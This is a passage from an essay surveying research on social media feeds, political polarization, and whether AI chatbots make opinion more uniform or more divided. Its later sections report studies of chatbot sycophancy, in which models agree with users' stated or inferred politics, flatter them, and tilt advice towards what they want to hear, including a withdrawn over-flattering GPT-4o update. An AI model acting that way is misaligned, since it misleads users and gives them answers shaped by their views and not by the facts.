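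Newer experiments changed people's feeds and followed participants for longer. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) used a language model to find posts expressing partisan hostility or contempt for democratic rules, and moved them up or down the feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five algorithms meant to reduce division on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) switched X's own algorithm on or off.

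| Experiment | Change | Users, including controls | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts | 727 | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party on a 100-degree scale |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts | 529 | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new algorithms | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller |
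| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Policy views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No significant change in policy views |

Affective polarization in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the algorithms Stray and colleagues tested reversed roughly two and a half years of that increase. But the effect on their full index was 0.027 standard deviations, about the size of the estimates that Nyhan and colleagues treated as close to zero, so the results differ less than the headlines "reduces polarization" and "not polarizing" do. The new algorithms did not improve people's knowledge of the news.

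The X result doesn't fit the idea of a filter bubble well. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats, Republicans and independents saw, so part of its influence was a slant common to all three groups. It also cut posts by news organizations from 27% of the feed to 11%. Democrats' views barely moved, although the sample was too small to be sure. If only Republicans and independents moved right, the parties moved further apart on policy, but their dislike of each other (affective polarization) didn't change.

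*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested Pariser's mechanism more directly. In a controlled experiment, ranking that combined personalization with a reward for engagement divided the audience more and increased its consumption of ideologically extreme material. The result doesn't show how much of the effect came from personalization alone, or whether people's beliefs changed.

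### Why a few weeks may not be enough

These experiments compare people whose feeds were changed with people whose feeds were not, in the same society and at the same time, so they cannot measure effects that social media has had on both groups. If politicians and journalists have learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm rewards them, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. A participant's friends also keep their old feeds and go on talking to the participant, much as Lazarsfeld's opinion leaders did. Stray and colleagues expect that changing a platform's algorithm for everyone would have a larger effect, partly for these reasons and partly because their browser extension did not work on phones.

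Past exposure can persist as well. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people who switched it off kept following the accounts they already had. This may be why removing an algorithm changes so little. (People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also differ from those who had not.)

The effect over many years depends on whether small changes add up. If a feed raised polarization by 0.03 standard deviations every three months for ten years, the total would be 1.2 standard deviations, about as much as the whole American increase since 1978. If the effect levelled off after the first three months, the total would still be 0.03. Stray and colleagues suspect that their six-month study was long enough for the effect on individual users to level off, which favours the smaller figure for any one person.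 But their design could not show how users, writers and politicians would later affect one another. Campante and Hojman's study of television could capture more of this because it compared whole counties, including voters and local politicians.

None of this is evidence that the long-run effect is large, and trends across countries suggest that social media is not the main cause of polarization. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro measured affective polarization in twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Social media spread through all twelve, but polarization rose in six, most of all in the United States, and fell in the other six. The three economists also found that between 1996 and 2012 American polarization grew most in the groups least likely to be online.

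### Did social media reveal opinions that were already there?

Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, thinks this debate pays too much attention to algorithms. In an essay that Public Seminar republished in 2025, he argues that editors and broadcasters used to keep many popular views out of public discussion, often for good reason. Social media let people voice those views and let audiences reward them. Politicians, influencers and ordinary people then discovered how many others agreed, and the views came to seem normal.

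Williams applies this mainly to right-wing populism. He cites research by Laurenz Guenther showing that European members of parliament are much more liberal than voters on immigration, crime and other cultural questions. The gap between the average voter and the average member is as large as the gap between conservative and socialist members. He also cites research by Joe Uscinski and others suggesting that belief in conspiracy theories is no more common than it used to be. In his view, people who think social media created these beliefs had not encountered them before.

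Tocqueville's silent dissenters would have behaved this way once they found each other. A study by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin supports the mechanism, though it did not involve social media. Shortly before the 2016 election, the researchers told some Americans that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. These participants became more willing to authorize a donation to an anti-immigration group publicly, but their willingness to do so privately hardly changed. The feed experiments can't test this account, because changing the posts people see for three months does not make them forget how many others share a once unmentionable opinion.

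Writing in Asia Times, the economist Noah Smith takes nearly the opposite view of who gained a voice. He argues that social media gave a "Shouting Class" of hostile status-seekers control of public debate and pushed the moderate majority aside. He wasn't replying to this essay, and he agrees with Williams that AI may bring expertise back into public debate. Smith cites a 2025 study by Petter Törnberg, which found that the most partisan users post the most about politics and that casual users are leaving. If so, people who treat their feed as a guide to public opinion will overestimate how common extreme views are. William Brady and colleagues found a similar overestimate in 2023 when they asked Twitter users how they had felt while writing political posts. Readers thought the writers had been more outraged than the writers reported.

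The Twitter audit is also evidence against the claim that platforms mostly give people what they want. As Milli and colleagues note, Twitter's internal tests showed that its algorithm kept people on the platform longer than a chronological feed did, yet users valued its political picks less. Williams accepts that algorithms make popular content worse. His account and Smith's can both be partly right, since a platform may reveal that millions of people hold a view and also make them look like a majority.

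### Early warnings about COVID-19

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization reported that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of the new coronavirus passing between people. China confirmed that it did six days later. Much of the American press remained calm. Around the end of the month the *Washington Post* told readers that flu was a much bigger threat for now, and Vox posted on Twitter that this was not going to be a deadly pandemic. (It deleted the post in March.)

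Some people online were already alarmed. On 30 January the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan asked on Twitter whether this was the pandemic that public health experts had warned about for years. By mid-February some Silicon Valley firms were asking visitors not to shake hands, which the news site Recode reported as a curiosity. An editor in the broadcast era might have dismissed such warnings as the work of cranks, but on social media they reached an audience weeks before most officials changed course.

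But false and exaggerated warnings circulated alongside the accurate ones. The epidemiologist Eric Feigl-Ding called the virus "thermonuclear pandemic level bad" based on an estimate of its contagiousness that the researchers soon lowered. Another group suggested that the virus contained pieces of HIV, then withdrew its paper within days. Readers could find accurate warnings in January, but they couldn't easily tell which ones were accurate.

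Hearing a warning from a trusted source seems to have changed how some Fox News viewers responded to the coronavirus. Tucker Carlson took the virus seriously from early February, while Sean Hannity played it down until mid-March. Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed older Fox viewers and found that Carlson's audience changed its behaviour earlier than Hannity's. Places where Hannity was more popular relative to Carlson had more cases and deaths in the early weeks. Both men spoke to conservatives, so Carlson's viewers could hear about the danger from a host on their own side. Even so, the country had divided along party lines by mid-March, when 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans in a Pew survey called the outbreak a major threat to the nation's health.

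### The belief that the 2020 election was stolen

Donald Trump claimed that fraud had cost him the 2020 election, and an unusual number of people investigated the claim. His campaign and its allies filed more than 60 lawsuits and lost nearly all of them. Georgia recounted about five million ballots by hand and confirmed the result. Trump's attorney general, William Barr, said that the Justice Department had found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the outcome. In 2021, Arizona's Republican senators commissioned a review from a firm whose head had promoted the fraud claims. The firm counted slightly more votes for Joe Biden than the official tally had.

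The belief that Biden won through fraud persisted. About a third of Americans held it in Monmouth University polls in both November 2020 and June 2021. The share of Republicans who accepted his election as legitimate fell from 39% in December 2021 to 31% in December 2023, according to polls by the *Washington Post* and the University of Maryland. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair tested whether people were telling pollsters what suited their party rather than what they believed, and concluded that most were sincere.

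A filter bubble is a poor explanation for belief in election misconduct, because every major newspaper carried the rebuttals and many believers knew of them. Believers distrusted the courts, officials and journalists who made the rebuttals, as members of an echo chamber do. This distrust may also be why seeing fewer like-minded posts on Facebook that autumn did not change people's views about election misconduct.

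Competition between outlets made correction harder, because an outlet that corrected its audience in 2020 risked losing it within days. Fox News was the first network to project that Biden would win Arizona, and some of its viewers left in anger for Newsmax, a smaller rival that was friendlier to claims of election fraud. Messages released in a defamation suit by Dominion, a maker of voting machines, showed Fox hosts and executives privately dismissing those claims while worrying about the lost audience. Fox settled for $787.5 million in 2023. Viewers who disliked Cronkite's view of Vietnam in 1968 had less choice, since the two other networks were reporting much the same war.

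### Forecasting the effects of a new medium

Pariser reasoned from what personalized systems could do, but Google turned out to personalize political results very little. Few people in 2011 predicted the problems that later audits found on Twitter and X, where the algorithm promoted hostile posts, and activists displaced news organizations. A forecast for a new medium is therefore worth little until somebody has recorded what real users see, and even then it can become outdated. X's owner can change its ranking at any time, so the rightward shift that Gauthier and colleagues measured in the summer of 2023 may not hold today.

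Short experiments have ruled out the large, quick effects on most users' opinions that many commentators assumed, but they leave open a wide range of possible effects on society as a whole. Narrowing that range requires records of what people believed, and what they thought others believed, from before nearly everyone used the medium. For social media, researchers mostly began collecting detailed records of what people saw after nearly everyone was already using it.

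## Why might shared AI models pull opinion together?

In 2026 several writers forecast that chatbots would undo some of the division they blamed on social media. Matthews classed chatbots with network television as converging media. In a 3 March essay, the philosopher Dan Williams called large language models a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards expert opinion, and Roper (2026) quotes this with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Later that month the *Financial Times* data journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued in a column that AI may be the opposite of social media. The column drew sceptical comments on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). Jerusalem Demsas had expected AI to make shared facts even scarcer, but in The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* she writes that she now suspects the reverse.

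Matthews's main example is the death of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot in her car in Minneapolis in January. People arguing on X about video of the shooting asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok answered no. It also answered no when someone asked whether lethal force had been justified, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

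Williams bases his forecast on his view that social media spread popular opinions that editors had kept out. He expects chatbots that rely on expert sources to weaken those opinions again, so he calls them "a kind of anti-social media", according to the news site Hvylya. In his account, people would converge on what experts currently believe. In late January 2020, for example, such a chatbot would probably have told everyone that flu was a bigger threat than the new coronavirus.

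### What the models have in common

Matthews and Demsas both attribute the similarity partly to overlapping training text. Demsas lists the largest sources in the training data for two older models, Google's T5 and Meta's Llama. The sources include Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, a patent database and a family of scientific journals. The overlap is an inference for today's leading models, because the companies don't publish their training data. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that models from different companies gave similar answers to open-ended requests. They could not establish why, but suggest that the companies may share data sources, or that text written by one model may end up in another's training data.

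A chatbot's steady, moderate tone comes more from preference training than from the earlier training to continue text. Mihm is therefore only partly right that a model tends towards the middle because it produces the most likely answer. The most likely continuation of a conspiracy theorist's post is more conspiracy theory, so a model trained only to continue text will often produce that.

That later training can turn a small majority into near-uniformity. Developers often build a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the standard version of this method multiplies the odds of A over B by

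(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. Suppose that the chatbot used to give A and B equally often, and that 55% of raters prefer A. With β at 1, it will now give A 55% of the time, like the raters. With β at 0.1, it will give A 88% of the time. Developers commonly use values well below 1.

Two studies offer evidence of this narrowing. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of chatbot answers, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models matched these judgements less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar quality overall. In earlier work on code, Wu and colleagues found that a model's programs varied less than the programs it had learned from, and that preference training reduced the variation further.

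Demsas argues that developers coach models to hedge, avoid fringe positions and follow mainstream experts. Consistent with this, Mihm cites a report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, in which chatbots gently pushed back on claims of election fraud. But preference training can also encourage sycophancy, so it doesn't necessarily favour expert views.

### Few suppliers and single answers

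Demsas reports that ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million weekly users. Only the largest companies and states can afford to train a leading model, and she argues that these companies also recruit from the same few thousand researchers, who carry their methods from one employer to the next. The concentration of users is well documented, but nobody has measured how much the shared workforce contributes to models giving similar answers.

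The shift from lists of links to single answers is easier to observe. In March 2025, according to a Pew study that Demsas cites, people were half as likely to click on a link when their search results included an AI summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with a summary, compared with 16% of those without one. Simple questions are more likely to trigger a summary, which may explain some of the difference. In a study from early 2026, the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when summaries appeared.

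People who stop at an AI summary don't choose which search results to follow. This matters for polarization because, in Robertson and colleagues' audit of Google, the gap between Democrats and Republicans widened when they made that choice. The format may also discourage doubt. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* quotes researchers who call chatbots "oracular" because they give a concise answer in one text box, often in an authoritative tone.

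The last proposed cause is commercial. Burn-Murdoch argues that AI companies compete to sell accurate tools and risk lawsuits when a chatbot produces something harmful, whereas social media companies profit from sensational posts. According to Hvylya, Williams similarly thinks that companies in pursuit of profit are now building something like the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed in the 1920s to assemble facts for citizens and officials.

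The most speculative of the five causes is that commercial pressure for accuracy is probably weakest on the questions that divide the public. Businesses that pay for working software soon notice when it fails, which gives AI developers a strong reason to make their models accurate about code. A person who asks whether immigration lowers wages usually can't check the answer, and may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

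### Burn-Murdoch's simulated voters

Burn-Murdoch also tried to measure which way each chatbot pulls opinion. According to Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had each chatbot discuss every topic several times with simulated users. The chatbot had no information about the politics of half of these users, while the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched simulated users with chatbots using YouGov polling on which platforms each party's supporters prefer.

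Grok nudged users towards the centre-right, which moved most of them to the right but moderated conservative hardliners. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly left but brought those on the far left back towards the centre. Even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics, on average they drew hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions.

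The test did not measure the beliefs of any real person. The simulated users were language models, as the organizational scientist James Rosen-Birch points out in UnHerd (2026). By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated the effect of each conversation with a fixed formula:

new opinion = 0.8 × user's starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's position

Under this formula, users become more moderate whenever the chatbot is less extreme than they are. On a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), a user at 9 who talks to a chatbot at 6 ends up at 8.4. The 20% weight on the chatbot's position is supposed to reflect a study in *Science* of how far chatbots can shift people's opinions. Rosen-Birch objects that researchers in that study had instructed the models to persuade, and that the results don't support a 20% shift for everyone.

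Even if the formula were right, the camps would remain divided. The variance table starts with two camps whose means are 3 and 7, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the left-wing camp uses a chatbot at 4 and the right-wing camp uses one at 6, the means move to 3.2 and 6.8, and each standard deviation falls to 1.6. Total variance drops from 8 to 5.8, but the share between the camps rises from 50% to 56%.

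The useful finding is that the chatbots' own positions were moderate, and stayed more moderate than the hardliners' even when the chatbots had information about a user's politics. Rosen-Birch accuses the column of ignoring sycophancy, which is too harsh, since the chatbots had this information for half the users. But a user persona is a poor substitute for months of real conversation stored in a chatbot's memory.

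### How often do models make the same mistake?

Similar models should also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Counting all shared answers would have been misleading, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

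| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on more of their errors when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Having more companies supply models would therefore not guarantee more independent opinions.

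The random baseline is easy to exceed. Some wrong options are tempting, and people would choose the same ones too. Some answer keys also contain errors, so models that agree on the right answer can appear to make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues did not compare the models with human test-takers, so their figures don't show that models share more errors than people do.

Shared errors make models less reliable as checks on one another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

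In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all of them attempted, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have got more than 94.8% right. Chen also estimated the rate of total failure from how often pairs of models failed together, and got only about 2%, so someone who checked only pairs would underestimate how often the whole group fails.

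With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The models may also have failed in different ways, since Chen counted wrong answers whether or not they matched. Still, when several chatbots agree, a user has less evidence than if the same number of independent sources agreed.

Neither study shows which way models err on public questions. Demsas thinks their mistakes lean towards mainstream opinion and are more like a confused Wikipedia editor's than a conspiracy forum's. If so, the mistakes will be hard to spot, because one that sounds like conventional wisdom gives readers no reason to check it.

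### How varied are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the answers using cosine similarity, as Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson did for people's knowledge. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

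Those numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests, but only as a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. It found that 20% to 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, its threshold for convergence. Much of the apparent sameness therefore comes from answering the same request.

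Some of the similarity remains, however. The answers that Jiang and colleagues collected exceeded 0.8 in similarity two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran the time request on 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers still mentioned a river, though they also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. Neither team collected answers from people, but Wenger and Kenett did in a 2025 study of creative tasks, and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

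Metaphors are some distance from beliefs about the world. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims. They put 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and the Berlin Wall, to 27 models. After splitting 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, they grouped those with the same meaning and calculated

diversity = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

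where *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be as varied as the real mixture. If a model made four claims equally often, its diversity would be 4. If one of the four made up 97% of its output and the others 1% each, its diversity would be about 1.2.

All 27 models were less varied than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 against 3,110 for search, so search was about 19% more varied. Wright and colleagues regard this gap as a minimum, because their method understates the variety of search. But hardly anyone reads 40 results on one topic, and someone who used to read only the top result may not have lost any variety by switching to a chatbot.

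Newer models gave more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Models also gave more varied claims when they consulted web pages before answering than when they answered without them, although larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues could compare the claims with both the English and local-language Wikipedias for eight countries, and for five of them the claims matched the English version more closely. A shared model could therefore make different countries more alike by spreading the English-language account of each country's history.

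### Do chatbots favour existing policy?

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested whether chatbots favor whatever is already in place. In one scenario, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

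The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas and varied the cost from 1% to 100%, presenting each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 answers, the six chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time for existing plans and 34% for new ones. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, so all six largely shared the tendency. Advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of it.

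Chatbots might only be repeating people's preference for the status quo, but some evidence suggests they may exaggerate it. In a study of moral dilemmas reported by PsyPost, models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people.

This tendency would pull opinion together within a country, towards its current laws, but it could push opinion in different countries apart. If one country pauses its wind turbines to protect birds and its neighbour doesn't, the same chatbot may advise each to keep its current policy.

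### Similar wording, different ideas

Studies that send identical requests to many models leave out the users, who ask different things and can change or reject the output. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked at people's finished work instead. He collected 61,565 programs submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, where programmers compete on the same data problem.

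Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long favoured 42, a reference to a joke in Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set such a number, the share using 42 rose from about 42% in late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 92% by May 2026.

Burtch then compared whole programs by their literal text and by the method they used. After ChatGPT's release the text became more alike, especially variable names and the routine steps of loading data and drawing charts. He found no comparable change in the methods. He attributes the difference to people telling an AI assistant which method they want and leaving the details to it.

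In Kaggle contests with more AI-written code, entries were also slightly more alike in method, by one of Burtch's two measures. Kaggle rewards people for beating their rivals, which gives them a reason to try something different. Few people have that incentive when they form an opinion about a tax.

His explanation suggests when opinions would converge. A man who asks a chatbot to polish his letter against a new housing development has already made up his mind and gets help only with the wording. If he asks whether the development is a good idea, he leaves the opinion to the chatbot too. Most people who consult chatbots about elections fall somewhere in between, because they ask what the candidates stand for and then decide for themselves, using facts the chatbot selected.

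### A digital Walter Cronkite?

Mihm compares the chatbot's calm summary to a "digital Walter Cronkite", and the two are similar in some respects. A few companies supply most of the chatbot answers, as three networks once supplied most of the television news, and both draw heavily on established institutions. Like each network, a chatbot also has to suit a mass audience, because its default answers go to hundreds of millions of people.

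But a broadcast was a public event. A supporter of the Vietnam War who watched Cronkite call it a stalemate knew that millions of others had just heard the same thing, and could expect colleagues to mention it the next morning. Someone who asks a chatbot about a war gets the answer alone, in words that may differ from anyone else's, and can't tell whether other people got the same judgement. Opinions could therefore converge without anybody noticing, and Tocqueville's silent dissenters could come to agree with most of their neighbours while still believing they were alone.

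Grok's replies on X, Matthews's main example, are a partial exception because people on both sides of an argument can read them in the same thread. This makes them more like a broadcast than most chatbot conversations are.

Chatbots also let people answer back, which C. Wright Mills thought a public needed and television didn't offer. A viewer who doubted Cronkite could only write to CBS, while a chatbot user can object at once and get a reply to that objection. This may help people whose doubts a general programme would never address. But the exchange normally stays private. A nurse who knows that a standard answer about a drug is out of date may get the chatbot to correct it in her conversation, while everyone else still gets the old answer.

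A model's answer also depends on how someone asks. Matthews expects this to matter little, because most people ask short questions without much context, and he believes only a minority of users drift far from the default. Demsas considers the objection that billions of people may use the same few models for opposite purposes, since a chatbot will write the strongest case for almost any position. She replies that the printing press also produced contradictory texts while a few institutions controlled what got printed. This is a good reply about who holds power over the medium, but it is less convincing about belief, because two people who ask the same model for opposite arguments will each come away with better reasons to disagree.

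## Why might personalized AI divide opinion?

Two people can get opposing answers from the same chatbot without asking for them. A chatbot may agree with an opinion that a user has just expressed, or adjust its answer to what it remembers or guesses about that user. People can also choose a chatbot because its answers fit their politics.

### How approval teaches a model to agree

The preference training that makes a model's default answers more uniform can also teach it to agree with whoever is asking. Timoneda explains in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) that this happens because raters tend to rank agreeable answers higher.

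The rankings depend on what the user wrote, so one round of training can push two users' opinions in opposite directions. Suppose a user writes that rent control works, and 55% of raters prefer the reply that agrees. Training magnifies small majorities, so the chatbot will mostly agree. If raters have the same slight preference when a user writes that rent control fails, the chatbot will mostly agree with that user too. This can happen even if the raters share neither opinion, as long as they slightly prefer replies that agree with the user to ones that argue.

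*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situation. Users trusted these chatbots more and preferred them. The study was about personal advice, but a company that trains on its users' ratings would reward the same behaviour in political conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

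Flattery also makes advice less informative. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* formally models an AI adviser that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to leave the user feeling well served. This adviser tilts its message towards what the user would like to be true. Users who don't expect the tilt mistake the flattery for evidence. Those who do expect it can discount the predictable part, but they still learn less because the message varies less with the facts.

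Developers can train against sycophancy, and they seem to do so more on some subjects than on others. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, in which scripted users revealed their opinions over several messages, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. All six systems moved towards the user's taste on pineapple on pizza. On climate change, four of them gave firm sceptics and firm believers answers within 0.2 points of each other on a 10-point scale, where 10 is the scientific consensus. Grok 4.3 was the main exception, averaging 9.64 for users who had revealed no opinion but 6.78 for strong sceptics. All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathized with it.

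Some researchers want chatbots to adapt more to individual users. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging raters' preferences fails people with minority preferences. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the trained model gives everybody direct answers. Gârbacea accepts that personalization could create filter bubbles but considers the risk manageable if developers limit how much models personalize. Many of the paper's examples concern style and expertise, where adapting to the user is mostly harmless. The argument is harder to accept for political values, which Gârbacea also lists among the preferences that averaging cannot reconcile.

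### What a chatbot infers about its user

A chatbot can also tailor its answer to an opinion the user never expressed. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models short news items about policy. Sometimes they added a description of the user's political type, such as "Committed Conservatives", and sometimes a first-person opinion instead. The description alone moved all 13 models towards the views they associated with that type.

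The models that responded most to descriptions tended to respond least to opinions. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), the Chinese model Kimi K2.5's answers shifted 15.8 points to the right when the description changed from left-wing to right-wing. When the stated opinion changed that way instead, its answers moved 5.2 points in the opposite direction. The answers of Meta's Llama 3.3 moved 4.6 points with the description and 10.3 with the opinion. A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have missed Kimi's sycophancy.

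Tailoring answers to a user's group can push against the user's own views. When a user described as a committed conservative expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi and one of OpenAI's open models still moved almost 7 points to the right. A conservative who favours a carbon tax might therefore hear mostly the objections to it. In the variance formula, this would reduce the spread within each camp as well as push the camps apart, because it steers unusual members back towards their side's average.

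This shift in the answers may also be hard to notice. When users stated an opinion, the share of answers that treated one side as the only defensible one rose from 18% to 38%. When users only described themselves, it rose to 30%, although the answers had clearly changed direction.

A single sentence about the user can greatly change a model's political answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put survey questions to six leading models. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of the most partisan questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the question began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when it came from a progressive Democrat.

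The change was smaller for Democrats partly because the answers had less room to move left. The models also seem to have assumed a left-leaning questioner. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an anonymous questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. If models treat ordinary users similarly, their answers will change most for conservatives who reveal their politics. La Banca (2026) reports that researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil also found that models tend to mirror a user's stated politics.

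Most people don't introduce themselves to a chatbot in this way, but it can often infer their politics anyway. Timoneda's scripted users never named a party or ideology, yet when they asked six systems to place them on a political scale, all six ranked them in roughly the right order. Only Grok carried its guess over to a new subject. After a conversation about abortion, its answers on gun control varied with the user's views on abortion.

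### Choosing a chatbot by its politics

Cable television let viewers pick a channel that suited their politics, and competing chatbots could let users do the same. Some conservatives have a motive to switch. Fox News reports complaints from the Media Research Center, a conservative group, and other critics that the leading chatbots rely on left-wing sources. Schaul tested the models for the *Washington Post* in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) and found some support for such complaints. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with left-leaning arguments alone, while Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time.

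People have been building alternatives for years. In 2023 David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, trained a model called RightWingGPT to give conservative answers and demonstrate the potential for bias, according to Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*. The conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck wants to use his AI system to teach Americans what he calls honest history. It draws on the country's founding documents and thousands of sermons from churches that the founders attended. A hostile article in The New Republic predicts that it will attract few people beyond Beck's existing fans.

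It is unclear how closely Americans' choice of chatbot follows their politics. Burn-Murdoch's simulation used polling on which platforms each party's supporters prefer, but someone may prefer a chatbot for its coding and never ask it about politics. Price, quality and whatever comes installed on their phone probably matter more to most people than a chatbot's ideology, since its politics affect only a small part of what it does. Politics are a large part of what readers pay for in a newspaper.

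Sorting also matters only if the products differ. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). The sixth, Grok, took clearly different positions on migration, crime and gender.

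### Is Grok a conservative chatbot?

xAI has promoted its assistant Grok as an alternative to assistants it considers too "woke". The strongest evidence that Grok now leans right comes from a study of the 2026 midterms by the research studio Convovo. The researchers asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose Republicans in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. In 39% of its answers, its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide.

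Timoneda found that Grok's answers to strong liberals about abortion became more conservative between February and July. In February, Grok 3 accommodated both sides. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), its answers averaged 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. By July, Grok 4.3 gave strong liberals answers between 3.9 and 4.7 and strong conservatives 0.83. If these results are typical, Grok could become a conservative option among chatbots, as Fox News is among television channels.

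Other evidence suggests that Grok differs less from its rivals. It contradicted many conservatives on X about the shooting of Renee Good, and other companies' models gave similar answers. In the *Washington Post*'s test in June, Grok too cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Its votes in the Convovo study seem to have depended on what it found online. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access.

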